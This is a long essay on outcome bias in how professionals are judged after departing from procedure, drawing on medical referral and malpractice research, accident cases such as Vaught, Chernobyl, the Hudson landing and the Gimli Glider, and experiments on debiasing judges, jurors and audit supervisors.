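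The difference between men and women is harder to justify. A patient's death predicted later deaths no better for female surgeons than for male surgeons. It is also unlikely that the men had operated on sicker patients in ways the records do not show. The hidden difference would have to be very large, because a man who lost a patient from the least risky tenth lost about as many referrals as a woman who lost one from the seventh tenth. Sarsons suggests that physicians attribute a surprising result to ability or to chance depending on what they already believe about male and female surgeons. A plant manager could likewise call one operator reckless and another unlucky when both opened the valve on the same evidence.

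Physicians reacted less to a death when they had a longer history with the surgeon. The gap between male and female surgeons disappeared after about 22 successful operations in the previous year. This is roughly how a sensible judge would behave, because one failure should count for less against a long record.

Surgeons who lose patients may differ from those who do not, even after careful matching. *Effect of patient death on referrals to cardiac specialists* (Haye, 2024) reduced this problem by comparing pairs of physicians and heart surgeons who had just experienced a death with pairs who would experience one five quarters later. Referrals still fell significantly. Because all the surgeons lost a patient at some point, the fall cannot come from a permanent difference between surgeons who lose patients and surgeons who never do. But a recent decline in a surgeon's work might still explain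 both the death and the lost referrals.

### Malpractice claims

A malpractice case resembles a disciplinary hearing in that the patient has to show that the care fell below a professional standard. In *Relation between Negligent Adverse Events and the Outcomes of Medical-Malpractice Litigation*, Brennan, Sox and Burstin (1996) followed 51 New York claims in which physicians had already reviewed the hospital records for a research project. By the end of 1995, 46 had closed. Patients received money in 10 of the 24 cases where the reviewers had found no injury from treatment, 6 of the 13 where they had found an injury but no negligence, and 5 of the 9 where they had found a negligent injury. Patients with a permanent disability received money in seven cases out of eight. Disability was the only factor that significantly predicted payment.

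The study is too small to show that the legal system punishes doctors for harm and ignores how they behaved. Patients received money in 56 per cent of the cases with negligence and 43 per cent of the others, but only nine cases involved negligence, so a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The reviewers will also have misjudged some cases, which makes any link between negligence and payment look weaker than it is. They could see from the records how each patient had fared, and this may have affected their findings, as it did when anaesthetists reviewed cases in which the injury described had been altered.

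The effect of disability could also arise without outcome bias. Compensation is supposed to be larger when the harm is worse, so patients with worse injuries have more reason to pursue a claim. A patient with a weak case and a permanent disability may persist until the insurer settles, while a patient with an equally weak case and a minor injury gives up. Payment would then depend on disability even if nobody judged the doctor more harshly because of it.

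Other research found that conduct mattered a great deal. *Medical malpractice*, an empirical study of litigation, found that the quality of care was extremely important in determining whether defendants were liable. Sloan and Hsieh's *Variability in Medical Malpractice Payments* combined closed claims from Florida with reports of jury verdicts. It found that patients were more likely to receive money when the defendant appeared liable according to a panel of experts and other sources.

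*Medical malpractice* offers an explanation of how both harm and negligence can matter in malpractice claims. Patients often cannot tell at first whether anyone was negligent, so they sue partly to find out. They then drop the case if negligence looks unlikely and settle for a payment if it looks likely. On this account, a bad outcome prompts the suit, but its result depends largely on the evidence about the doctor's conduct.

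Most negligent doctors never face such an inquiry. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) estimated that negligent care in New York State caused 27,179 injuries, compared with 3,570 malpractice claims, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. Even this ratio overstates the chance that a negligent injury leads to a claim, because most of the claims they examined did not concern injuries they classed as negligent. The figures also exclude negligence that injured nobody, so claims cannot show how a court would treat the same lapse if the patient had been lucky.

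### The same breach with and without harm

The sports records isolate luck well, but the players broke no safety rule. Malpractice claims involve professional standards, but the cases differ in many ways besides luck. A more direct test of the valve case would use disciplinary or licensing decisions about a single kind of breach that only sometimes caused harm. Suppose an airline requires pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft is still too fast at a certain height, and uses flight data to identify every crew that lands anyway. If gusts push a few of these aircraft off the runway, the airline's records would show whether those crews were penalized more heavily than crews who landed just as fast in calmer air.

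The comparison works only if the airline finds harmless breaches as reliably as harmful ones. If colleagues have to report the harmless ones, they might mention only the most extreme. Suppose an ordinary breach brings a one-week suspension, an extreme one brings two weeks, and harm adds another week. The crews who ran off the runway, most of whom committed ordinary breaches, would typically receive two weeks, and so would the crews reported for extreme but harmless breaches. The airline would seem to ignore outcomes, although harm had doubled the penalty for an ordinary breach.

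## Accident cases: departures praised, blamed and judged again

Accident investigators rarely have thousands of similar cases to compare, but they can learn much more about a single case, including which rule applied, what the operator knew and who judged the operator afterwards. They cannot separate luck from conduct as cleanly as an experiment can. The best-known cases drew attention because they ended in disaster or a remarkable escape, and nobody wrote a report on operators who did much the same thing on an ordinary day. Cases also differ, so when two operators receive different verdicts, the reason may be that they acted differently.

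### The nurse and the medicine cabinet

On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to fetch the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. Nurses there took drugs from a computerised cabinet that normally released only the drugs on a patient's list, but they could override this limit to get many others. The hospital intended overrides for urgent orders.

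Vaught searched for "VE" without realising that the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that she then used the override and searched for "VE" again. This time the search brought up vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Vaught gave it to Murphey without reading the label, and left. Murphey died the next day.

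Overriding the cabinet seems to have been ordinary practice. Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses did it every day, and LAist reports her saying that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. A prosecution witness, also a former Vanderbilt nurse, testified that all the hospital's nurses were facing delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get round them. The hospital has neither confirmed nor denied this. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, says that bypassing the safety feature may look different to people who know that nurses do it routinely.

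Prosecutors nevertheless called the override reckless and based the charge of reckless homicide partly on it. In March 2022 the jury acquitted Vaught of that charge (WKYU, 2023) and convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge imposed three years of probation. Broadly, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and ignores it, while a negligent person should have noticed the risk but did not. The jury gave no reasons, but its verdict fits a nurse who did not know what she was holding better than one who knew the override was dangerous and used it anyway.

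The harmless overrides are not fully comparable to the fatal one, because Vaught made other errors after it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nurse convicted in patient's death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary* (2026) notes that she overlooked several warnings, including one on the bottle cap that read "Warning: Paralyzing Agent". Unlike Versed, vecuronium is a powder that a nurse has to mix with liquid. Nobody monitored Murphey after the injection, although Vaught said that another nurse had told her this was unnecessary. No delay forced her to use the override, since a pharmacist had approved the sedative ten minutes earlier and the cabinet would have released it under its generic name.

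A fairer comparison would be with nurses who used the override, did not read the label and happened to pick up the right drug. Nobody knows how many there were, because a nurse who does this has no reason to report it and may not remember it.

Tennessee regulators reached different decisions about Vaught's licence on the same facts. The Tennessee Court of Appeals' *RaDonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board of Nursing* gives the sequence. In October 2018, after an internal investigation, the state health department told Vaught that the matter did not merit further action. In December it reopened the case on a new complaint about the same events. The nursing board held a hearing in July 2021, revoked her licence and fined her $3,000. The minutes of that hearing, Tennessee Board of Nursing's *Disciplinary Hearing* (2021), list a panel of three advanced practice nurses and one practical nurse. On the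 second morning, the panel heard closing arguments, deliberated and voted within two hours.

According to Nevada State University's *Protecting Against Error*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices called the revocation a "travesty on top of tragedy" and thought outcome bias had probably influenced it. But Murphey had been dead for ten months when the department closed the case, so her death alone cannot explain why officials changed their minds. The hospital had not reported the error to regulators, although the law required it to, and had told the medical examiner that Murphey died of natural causes. Between the two decisions, federal inspectors investigated the hospital and the error became public. That publicity may have done more than her death to change the decision.

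A hospital investigator takes the opposite view in the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' *The Nurse Rodonda Vought Case*, arguing that a nursing board exists to protect the public and not the profession. The investigator adds that Vaught's conduct matches the first example of unprofessional conduct in the rules, intentionally or negligently injuring a patient. That example requires an injury, so a nurse who made the same mistakes with a harmless drug would not have committed the offence.

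The appeal court relied much less on the death. In March 2025 it upheld the revocation, mainly because Vaught had admitted that she did not check the vial. A hospital pharmacist had written after the trial that the cabinet's settings could lead a nurse to see the drug she expected. The judges said that the board could have heard this evidence at the hearing, and that it would not have outweighed the admission. The same reasoning would apply to a nurse whose patient survived, but such a nurse would probably never have come before the court.

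The verdicts also depended on whom officials chose to judge. A state investigator testified that the health department thought the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", yet the hospital was not punished. A department lawyer had explained that the department could impose discipline for a malpractice error only if it amounted to gross negligence.

People who accept that the hospital failed can still fault the nurse. Matthew Garvey, a former colleague of Vaught's who decided to study law because of her prosecution, told the Inquirer that he would have fired her and that the nursing board should have acted at once. Others changed the rules and the equipment. Kentucky passed a law in 2024 giving health workers immunity for mistakes at work, and the two largest makers of drug cabinets updated their machines so they can now require a nurse to type more than two letters of a drug's name.

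### Buckets of uranium and an aircraft without controls

Vaught's fatal error was a failure to notice something. Other operators depart from normal practice on purpose, and some of them save lives while others cause deaths. Besnard and Greathead (2003), in *A cognitive approach to safe violations*, compare two such cases, a nuclear accident at Tokaimura in Japan in 1999 and the crash-landing of United Airlines Flight 232 in Iowa in 1989. They argue that an investigator cannot tell from a violation alone whether safety suffered. They give a key role to the accuracy of the operators' mental model, their understanding of how the system works.

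At Tokaimura, three workers were preparing uranium fuel for an experimental reactor. The licensed procedure limited each batch to 2.4 kilograms of uranium and sent the solution through a tall, narrow column, from which neutrons escape too easily for a chain reaction to start. To save time, the workers mixed the solution in steel buckets and poured it into a wide tank, where fewer neutrons escape. By the seventh bucket the tank held about 16 kilograms of uranium, and a chain reaction began. Two of the workers died of radiation sickness. The company had been departing from its licence for years, and had an unauthorised manual that allowed the buckets. In 2003 a Japanese court convicted the company and six employees, including managers.

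On United 232, the tail engine broke apart and its fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could no longer move any of the control surfaces. The airline had no procedure for losing all three systems, because the manufacturer had considered that practically impossible. The crew found that they could steer roughly by giving one of the remaining engines more power than the other. An off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger came forward to work the throttles. The aircraft broke up on the runway at Sioux City, and 112 of the 296 people on board died.

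The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents, praised the crew highly despite those deaths. It had asked other pilots to try the landing in a simulator and concluded that nobody could train for it reliably. The NTSB was therefore comparing the result with what other competent pilots could have achieved, which is much more informative than the death toll. By that standard, 184 survivors also looks like a very good result, so we cannot tell from this case how investigators would have judged the same flying if everyone had died.

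Besnard and Greathead's explanation fits both cases. The workers did not understand that the shape of the tank mattered, whereas the pilots learned how their damaged aircraft responded and used that knowledge. The pilots could also see the effect of each change of power and correct it if it was wrong, an advantage that had little to do with their prior understanding. The workers received no warning from the first six buckets, and each one probably made them more confident.

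The first six buckets also show why anyone judging operators should establish what they understood without relying on the result. If the order had been a little smaller, the same workers with the same false belief would have finished safely, and a supervisor might have admired their speed. An investigator can instead ask what the workers' training covered, which at Tokaimura included very little about chain reactions.

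Workers whose employer never explained the danger of a wide tank may have held their false belief in good faith. In that case, the managers who should have explained the danger are more culpable than the workers. The two cases are also less alike than the word "violation" suggests. The workers broke a good rule, but no procedure covered the pilots' situation, so most of what the pilots did would count as improvisation in Reason's classification.

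### The landing on the Hudson

A simulator can also help to test a widely admired decision. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB's official report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), examines several choices that critics might have attacked if the landing had gone badly.

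Sullenberger made a small departure from the checklist for a double engine failure by immediately starting the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. Airbus had written the three-page checklist on the assumption that the aircraft would be above 20,000 feet. Starting the unit was the eleventh step, after attempts to restart the main engines and two 30-second waits. The crew never got past the ninth step, so they would not have started the unit if they had followed the order. The NTSB concluded that the early start kept the aircraft's main electrical supply going, and with it the computer protection against a stall.

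The start was easy to justify on what the captain knew. The checklist called for it below 25,000 feet, and the aircraft was already far below that. Starting early had very little downside and protected him against a loss of power. It would have been just as sensible if the aircraft had broken up on the water. The NTSB praised the step partly for its result, saying that it "improved the outcome of the ditching". But the agency also used the departure to find a fault in the procedure, which is worth doing however a flight ends. It recommended that designers of emergency checklists consider the order of critical items, and gave this step as an example.

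Sullenberger's flap setting also differed from the checklist. He used flaps 2, but the ditching instructions, which the crew had no time to reach, called for flaps 3. The NTSB noted that flaps 3 would have let the aircraft fly more slowly, but found his choice reasonable given his experience and the limited guidance available to pilots at the time.

The decision not to return to an airport was much more important. Investigators asked pilots to fly the same emergency in an engineering simulator and to turn back as soon as the engines failed. Fifteen of these runs produced usable data:

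| Destination | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

The simulator pilots knew what was about to happen and had already decided what to do. Sullenberger had to notice the loss of thrust, take over from the first officer and work out whether the engines would recover. He took control about 12 seconds after the bird strike and called for the checklist five seconds later. In the one run that allowed a realistic 35 seconds to recognise the problem and decide, the pilot tried to reach runway 13 and failed. Engineers who later applied automatic flight-planning software to the accident found that LaGuardia was reachable only if the turn began within about 16 seconds, which would have left Sullenberger about four seconds to decide after taking the controls.

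A single delayed run is weak evidence, but the NTSB's conclusion that the river offered the best chance of survival can be supported without it. Even with advance warning, nearly half of the attempts failed. A direct return to LaGuardia would have crossed Manhattan, so a failed attempt could also have killed people on the ground. Sullenberger told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because the aircraft would then have been too low to go anywhere else. He could see these risks at the time, though he could not know the exact odds.

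Landing on the river was risky too. In the simulator, pilots tried to touch down on water at the shallow angle assumed in the aircraft's ditching certification. They managed it in only one of 12 usable runs, flown by an Airbus test pilot using a special technique. The real aircraft came down at 3.4 degrees, compared with a target of half a degree, and the impact damaged the fuselage. The NTSB found that Sullenberger flew more slowly than he intended, partly because of stress and workload, and that this contributed to the hard landing. It also acknowledged that, by luck, the aircraft carried life rafts that the route did not require.

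When the NTSB released its findings, MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) asked what people would have been saying if there had been no miracle. They would probably have cited the simulated landings on runway 13, five of which succeeded out of seven. The reply that the simulator pilots knew in advance what would happen would have been just as correct after a fatal crash, but much harder to make in front of the passengers' families.

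### The captain who kept to the checklists

The captain of Swissair Flight 111, the pilot in the double-bind example, faced that harsher kind of judgement in 1998. He kept to the smoke checklists before the crash off Nova Scotia, while the co-pilot favoured a faster descent. Dekker takes this contrast from a newspaper article by William Carley, published less than five months after the crash. The Globe and Mail (2000) later reported that simulations showed the pilots might have been able to land at Halifax if they had understood how dire the situation was and made an immediate emergency descent. The investigator in charge of the official inquiry said he did not know of any landing simulations.

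The qualification "if they had understood" is important because the crew did not at first recognise the fire. According to ALPA's *Swissair 111*, a pilots' union account of the inquiry, they noticed an odd smell and a little smoke, and concluded that it came from the air conditioning. The fire was above the cockpit ceiling, where they could not see it. They decided to divert to Halifax, but less than nine minutes after they began to descend, conditions in the cockpit rapidly became much worse.

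Their training also encouraged them to treat smoke as a problem a checklist could fix. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Supporting technical information* describes a Swissair simulator session in which a crew dealt with smoke of unknown origin by turning a selector switch. Under the instructor's script, the smoke cleared when the switch reached a certain position. In the same session, the crew practised an emergency descent and landing for an uncontrolled cargo fire. Pilots trained this way would naturally start with the checklist when they saw some smoke but no fire.

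The aircraft was also heavy with fuel. In the radio transcript in iNFOnews' *'We are declaring emergency now'*, the controller told the crew they had thirty miles to fly to the runway, and they answered that they needed more. A minute and a half later they gave their weight as 230 tonnes and asked whether they could dump fuel during the descent. An emergency descent would have meant landing a very heavy aircraft at an unfamiliar airport to guard against a fire they had no clear sign of.

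The Canadian board later calculated what would have happened if the crew had made the fastest possible descent. A passage from its report, which a member of a pilots' forum quotes in *TSB Report on Swiss Air 111*, gives the times, here in Coordinated Universal Time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:24:09 | The autopilot disconnects, the first failure the pilots could notice. On the fastest descent, the aircraft would have been about five nautical miles from the runway |
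| 01:24:42 | The pilots declare an emergency |
| 01:25:41 | The flight recorders stop. On the fastest descent, the aircraft would have been about 700 feet above the runway |
| 01:26:17 | The earliest time at which the aircraft could have crossed the start of the runway |
| 01:26:52 | The earliest time at which it could have stopped |

The aircraft's systems would therefore have been failing one after another over its last miles, and the recorders would have stopped 36 seconds before it reached the runway. The board concluded that, from the first smell onwards, the fire left too little time to land at Halifax. If so, the crash is not evidence against the captain, because it would have happened whether his choice was sound or reckless.

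The calculation does not show that he chose well, however. He did not know that the fire would bring the aircraft down whatever he did, and a captain who ignores what looks like a real chance of escape makes a bad decision even if it later turns out that there was none. Judging him on what he knew at the time means asking what a little smoke, a familiar explanation and a very heavy aircraft justified. On those facts, finding out more before descending to land seems defensible, though descending at once would have been too. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada gave no verdict on him, and the opening of its *In-Flight Fire Leading to Collision with Water* explains that assigning fault is not the board's function.

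The checklist was a poor guide in any case. According to the NTSB report on Flight 1549, completing it would have taken 20 to 30 minutes, but the crash came only about 20 minutes after the first sign of trouble. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent industry body, later published a shorter template for smoke and fire that prompts crews to consider landing immediately. A captain who made the same choice today would have different guidance, so a judge could fairly be stricter without criticising the captain of 1998.

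### Chernobyl in 1986 and 1992

The case against the captain of Swissair 111 weakened as investigators learned more about the fire, whereas the Chernobyl investigators learned more about the rules themselves. In April 1986 the night shift at the Soviet nuclear power station was testing whether a turbine could briefly keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down. The reactor's power fell much too low, and the operators pulled out most of the control rods to raise it. They went ahead with the test, and when someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

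A few months later the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, published its first report, INSAG-1. The report relied heavily on what Soviet officials had said at a meeting in Vienna, and it blamed the accident mainly on violations by the operators. They had allegedly run the reactor at a forbidden power level, switched off safety systems and left too few control rods in the core. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the station's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer to ten years each in a labour camp. The two operators who had been at the controls had already died from radiation.

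The group revised its account in 1992, in INSAG-7, after Soviet experts released more information. Several of the supposed violations had broken no rule. No regulation prohibited running the reactor at such low power, for instance, although one should have. The procedures also allowed the operators to block a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbines stopped. The operators did break the rule on the minimum number of control rods, but the rules did not explain that this number was vital to an emergency shutdown, and the control desk had no convenient display of it.

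The report also described a serious flaw in the control rods. They had graphite sections at their lower ends, which briefly increased the reaction at the bottom of the core when the rods entered from their highest position. Under the conditions of that night, pressing the shutdown button could therefore increase the reaction instead of stopping it. Specialists had seen the problem in tests in 1983, but nobody had properly warned the operators, who had every reason to think the button they pressed would make the reactor safe.

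INSAG-7 still found that the Chernobyl operators' decision to continue the test in such an unplanned state had been badly misjudged, and it criticised the safety culture of the whole Soviet nuclear industry. But it put much more of the blame on the reactor's design than INSAG-1 had. Both reports dealt with the same explosion, so the outcome cannot explain the change in judgement. Between the two reports, the reviewers had learned what the rules actually required and what the operators had no way of knowing.

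This also casts doubt on Chernobyl as the standard example, in Reason's classification, of a "misvention", a mistaken departure from a good rule. Reason's interest in violations began with this accident, and *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* describes a series of "ill-judged but deliberate deviations" just before the explosions. Judging by INSAG-7, some of these were not deviations, and one important rule was poor because nobody had told the operators what it was for. A reviewer who takes the list of broken rules from an early report can therefore misjudge an operator even without outcome bias.

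### The captain who ran out of fuel

Airlines sometimes discipline pilots even when everyone survives. On 23 July 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 flying from Montreal to Edmonton, later known as the Gimli Glider, ran out of fuel at 41,000 feet. Captain Robert Pearson, an experienced glider pilot, glided it to a former air force base at Gimli, Manitoba, where people had gathered for motor racing on one of the old runways. He lost height by flying the aircraft partly sideways, a technique familiar to glider pilots, and landed without serious injury to any of the 69 people on board.

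The departure from the rules had come before take-off. The fuel gauges were blank, and the airline's list of equipment that must work before a flight did not allow the aircraft to leave in that state. Pearson had misunderstood a conversation with the previous captain and thought the aircraft had already been flying with blank gauges. Maintenance staff had also signed it off. The 767 was new to the airline, the list was still changing, and pilots had come to rely on the maintenance department's approval.

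Ground staff therefore measured the fuel with a dipstick and found 7,682 litres. The flight needed 22,300 kilograms. To convert litres into kilograms, they and the pilots used the figure 1.77, which was on the fuel paperwork but gave the weight in pounds:

7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597, which they took to be kilograms

(22,300 − 13,597) / 1.77 = 4,917 litres to add

The correct figure was about 0.8 kilograms per litre. The aircraft left with about 12,600 litres, or 10,100 kilograms, less than half of what it needed. Staff measured the fuel again during a stop in Ottawa and made the same mistake.

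Air Canada demoted Pearson for six months and suspended the first officer, Maurice Quintal, for two weeks. A public inquiry led by Judge George Lockwood placed most of the responsibility on the airline. On earlier aircraft, a flight engineer had calculated the fuel, and the airline never clearly reassigned the task when it bought an aircraft that needed only two pilots. The inquiry praised the crew's skill, and in 1985 the international air sports federation gave both pilots a diploma for outstanding airmanship.

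The airline and the federation were judging different acts, so the praise did not reverse the criticism. Pearson could deserve criticism for accepting an aircraft with blank gauges and praise for landing it. The safe landing does not excuse the first decision, which had already turned out badly when the engines stopped. Other crews who tried the landing in a simulator reportedly crashed, so the praise for Pearson's flying does not depend only on his passengers' survival.

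The discipline is harder to justify than the award. Several people made the same calculation error, which suggests that a comparable captain could easily have made it too. The airline had also not clearly divided the work among them. Accepting the blank gauges was more clearly Pearson's own decision, although he had a maintenance approval. The airline probably would not have punished him if the tanks had happened to hold enough fuel.

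### Outcome or merits

In the table below, a verdict "tracked the outcome" if the same conduct would probably have been judged differently after a different outcome. It "tracked the merits" if the reasons for it concern what the operator did and knew, and would still hold after a different outcome. These classifications are estimates because we can't test them.

| Verdict | Result | What the verdict tracked |
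|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's health department takes no action against Vaught (2018) | Patient died | Not the outcome |
| The nursing board revokes Vaught's licence (2021) and the appeal court upholds this (2025) | Patient died | The merits in the court's main reason, but the death and the publicity led to the case |
| A jury convicts Vaught of negligent homicide (2022) | Patient died | Both, since homicide requires a death |
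| A court convicts the Tokaimura company and six employees (2003) | Two workers died | Both |
| The NTSB praises the crew of United 232 | 112 died, 184 survived | The merits, by comparison with other pilots |
| The NTSB supports the landing on the Hudson (2010) | Everyone survived | Mostly the merits |
| A newspaper suggests that the Swissair 111 crew could have landed (2000) | Everyone died | The outcome, since it relied on knowing how bad the fire was |
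| INSAG-1 blames the Chernobyl operators (1986) | Reactor exploded | The merits, but with wrong information about the rules |
| INSAG-7 shifts much of the blame to the design (1992) | Reactor exploded | The merits |
| Air Canada disciplines Pearson for the fuel error | Everyone survived | Partly the outcome, since the engines had stopped |
| The air sports federation honours Pearson for the landing (1985) | Everyone survived | Both |

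## Tests of methods for keeping the outcome out of the judgement

Researchers have tried several ways of keeping the outcome out of a judgement, mostly on invented cases. The easiest is to warn the judge about the bias. Researchers have also given judges an extra task or a second case for comparison, or withheld the outcome.

### Warnings and instructions

Fischhoff asked students to ignore the outcome they had read about, but they still overestimated how likely it had been. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) lists later attempts that also failed, including urging people to try harder, rewarding them for unbiased answers and telling them about the bias.

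Their own experiment tested an instruction from a judge. Seventy-six Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator through the winter to raise the bridge if ice or a loose boat threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent. One group acted as a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors and heard that the city had decided not to hire the operator, that the river had flooded and that a bakery was suing.

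Of the committee members, 24 per cent would have hired the operator, but 57.7 per cent of the jurors held the city liable for not doing so. The judge asked a third group to consider how events could have turned out differently, once before the witnesses spoke and again, at more length, before the verdict. Of these jurors, 56.0 per cent held the city liable, so the instruction had almost no effect.

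The committee was probably closer to the truth than the jurors, although Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. A witness said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8 per cent, and a flood also needed something to block the bridge.

Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reports a more hopeful result from 132 people recruited online. Each read about either a political rally, after which an attendee killed two politicians, or a prank that injured an elderly person. Half first read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of things they know have happened. The warned participants put the likelihood of injury at 41.9 per cent on average, and the others put it at 56.0 per cent.

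Conklin thinks the warning worked because it came before the facts, whereas earlier warnings had come after them. But no group received the same warning afterwards, so the experiment did not test timing. It also had no group that judged the cases without knowing the outcome, so 41.9 per cent may be too high, too low or about right. Telling people that they tend to guess too high also strongly hints that they should guess lower, which they can do without judging any better.

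The wording of the instruction may matter more. Conklin quotes two instructions that Clarkson and colleagues tested in 2002 on people judging an auditor. One, which described hindsight bias and mentioned that researchers had found it in jurors, had no effect. The other, which worked, added that the auditor could not have had the later information and that using it would be "inappropriate and unfair". In the large replication of the heart operation study, most people thought that the outcome should count, and a description of the bias gives such people no reason to change their minds. But even a clear prohibition can fail. In a study of patent cases, participants who were told not to consider the inventor's solution still found the invention more obvious in hindsight.

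### Arguing for a different ending

Arkes and colleagues had more success in 1988 by making people state reasons why other outcomes might have occurred. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their own instruction fell short because it did not require this, and a juror can hear a request to imagine alternatives without imagining any. Conklin cites another study in which having mock jurors rank the likelihood of alternative outcomes also reduced the bias.

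Considering alternative outcomes has worked less well with professionals. Anderson and colleagues tested two remedies on 157 American state judges in *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions*. One made the judges' evaluations significantly more favourable to the auditor, but according to Conklin, considering alternative outcomes made no difference.

An investigator of the wrecked vent line could still use the exercise by writing down why the pressure might really have been high and what would then have happened to the vessel. This would remind the investigator why the operator opened the valve. But the exercise mainly corrects estimates of the odds, and an investigator who already accepts the true odds may still judge the decision more harshly because it ended badly.

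### Auditors who find nothing

Auditors often have to decide whether to investigate a warning sign in a client's accounts. Investigating takes time and can annoy the client, and most warning signs turn out to have innocent explanations. Researchers call a willingness to investigate "professional skepticism". In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) tested how supervisors rate staff who investigate for good reason. Supervisors gave significantly lower ratings when the investigation found no misstatement in the accounts, according to Schaefer and Brazel's summary in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*.

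Supervisors did not reward a fruitless investigation even when the auditor had kept them informed and they had approved it, which meant they had already judged the work before knowing its outcome. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, note that supervisors also did not reward it when the auditor had recorded the reasons for it in the budget file, or when the client's audit committee was likely to shield the team from the costs. If a plant asks operators to document their reasons for departing from procedure, managers may therefore still ignore those reasons once something breaks.

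Marshall, Mullis and colleagues dispute part of this. In two experiments with practising auditors, they separated the effects of the investigation, its result and the budget overrun. Like Brazel and his colleagues, they found that supervisors gave higher ratings to auditors who discovered a misstatement. But they concluded that supervisors were rewarding the discovery and did not penalise auditors who found nothing, even for going over budget. If so, the system discourages investigation less than Brazel and his colleagues feared, though two auditors who did the same work would still receive different ratings depending on whether the accounts contained a misstatement.

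One remedy that did work, tested in Brown and Millar's *A matter of perspective* (2023), was asking supervisors to imagine themselves in the staff auditor's position before rating the work. Mitchael's *A Mile in Their Shoes* describes how the supervisors thought about the auditor's experience and difficulties and jotted down a few notes. They then gave higher ratings to auditors who had found no misstatement than supervisors without the prompt did. They were also equally likely to rate good work "above expectations" whether or not it had uncovered a misstatement. The auditor in this case had behaved properly, however, so the result doesn't show whether the prompt would also make supervisors more sympathetic to a careless one.

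A single fair rating may not change how staff behave. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes an experiment with 112 practising auditors, half of whom learned that they had been rewarded for an earlier investigation that found nothing. These auditors were less likely to act on the next warning sign. Their questionnaire answers suggested that they thought they had been lucky and did not want to take the risk again. In a separate experiment with 71 accounting students, those who learned that their supervisor consistently supported such investigations became more likely to find and follow up warning signs. An operator whose manager defends a sound but failed departure only once may likewise attribute that support to the manager's mood.

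Some supervisors judge more fairly than others without being prompted. NC State's *How to Build a Team of ‘Appropriately Skeptical’ Financial Statement Auditors* reports a survey of 127 auditors who supervise juniors. Those who rewarded justified investigations that found nothing tended to be people who suspend judgement, who had received such rewards themselves, or who had worked where juniors and seniors consulted each other. Because this was a survey, it can't show that changing a firm's culture would make supervisors behave this way.

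### Judging two cases together

Joint evaluation, or judging two cases side by side, looked promising when Kneer and Machery asked people to compare a lucky and an unlucky person. Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, also expected it to help, but participants who judged two people together gave more weight to the outcomes than participants who judged only one of them. One person had meant to be fair but produced a bad result, and the other had been selfish but produced a good one. Joint evaluation also increased the weight given to outcomes when participants recommended how to divide funds between investment managers.

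Francesca Gino co-authored this paper, but Zhang states on Many Co-Authors that Sezer and Zhang collected and analysed all the data, and that only they had access to the surveys and files.

What the cases in each pair had in common may help reconcile the two findings. Kneer and Machery's cases differed only in luck, so comparing them made it obvious that luck was the only ground for a different verdict. In the experiments by Sezer and colleagues, the intentions also differed, and the contrast in results may have drawn attention away from the intentions. A board judging the operator who wrecked the vent line should therefore choose the second case carefully. An operator who opened the valve on the same evidence without causing damage would be a useful comparison, but one who waited and had an uneventful shift might only make the damage more noticeable.

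### Hiding the harm

Jurors are supposed to use the severity of an injury only to set compensation, but Greene (2021), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, describes research in which mock jurors also used it to decide whether the defendant was liable. Legal training does not remove the problem. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which 84 German judges read a case either with or without its outcome. Knowing the outcome biased their judgements of negligence.

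Courts can hide at least part of the outcome by splitting a trial. The jury first hears about the defendant's conduct and decides on liability, and hears about the extent of the harm only if it finds the defendant liable. In The Jury Expert, a publication for trial consultants, Matt Groebe reports a test of this using the drawbridge case. The table compares the results with those of Kamin and Rachlinski, showing the percentage of people who thought the city should hire the operator or, after the flood, held the city liable.

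| What participants knew | Kamin and Rachlinski | The Jury Expert |
|---|---|---|
| No flood had happened yet | 24 | 41 |
| A flood had happened, but not how bad it was | Not tested | 54 |
| A flood had happened, and what damage it did | 57.7 | 95 |
| The same, with the judge's instruction | 56.0 | Not tested |

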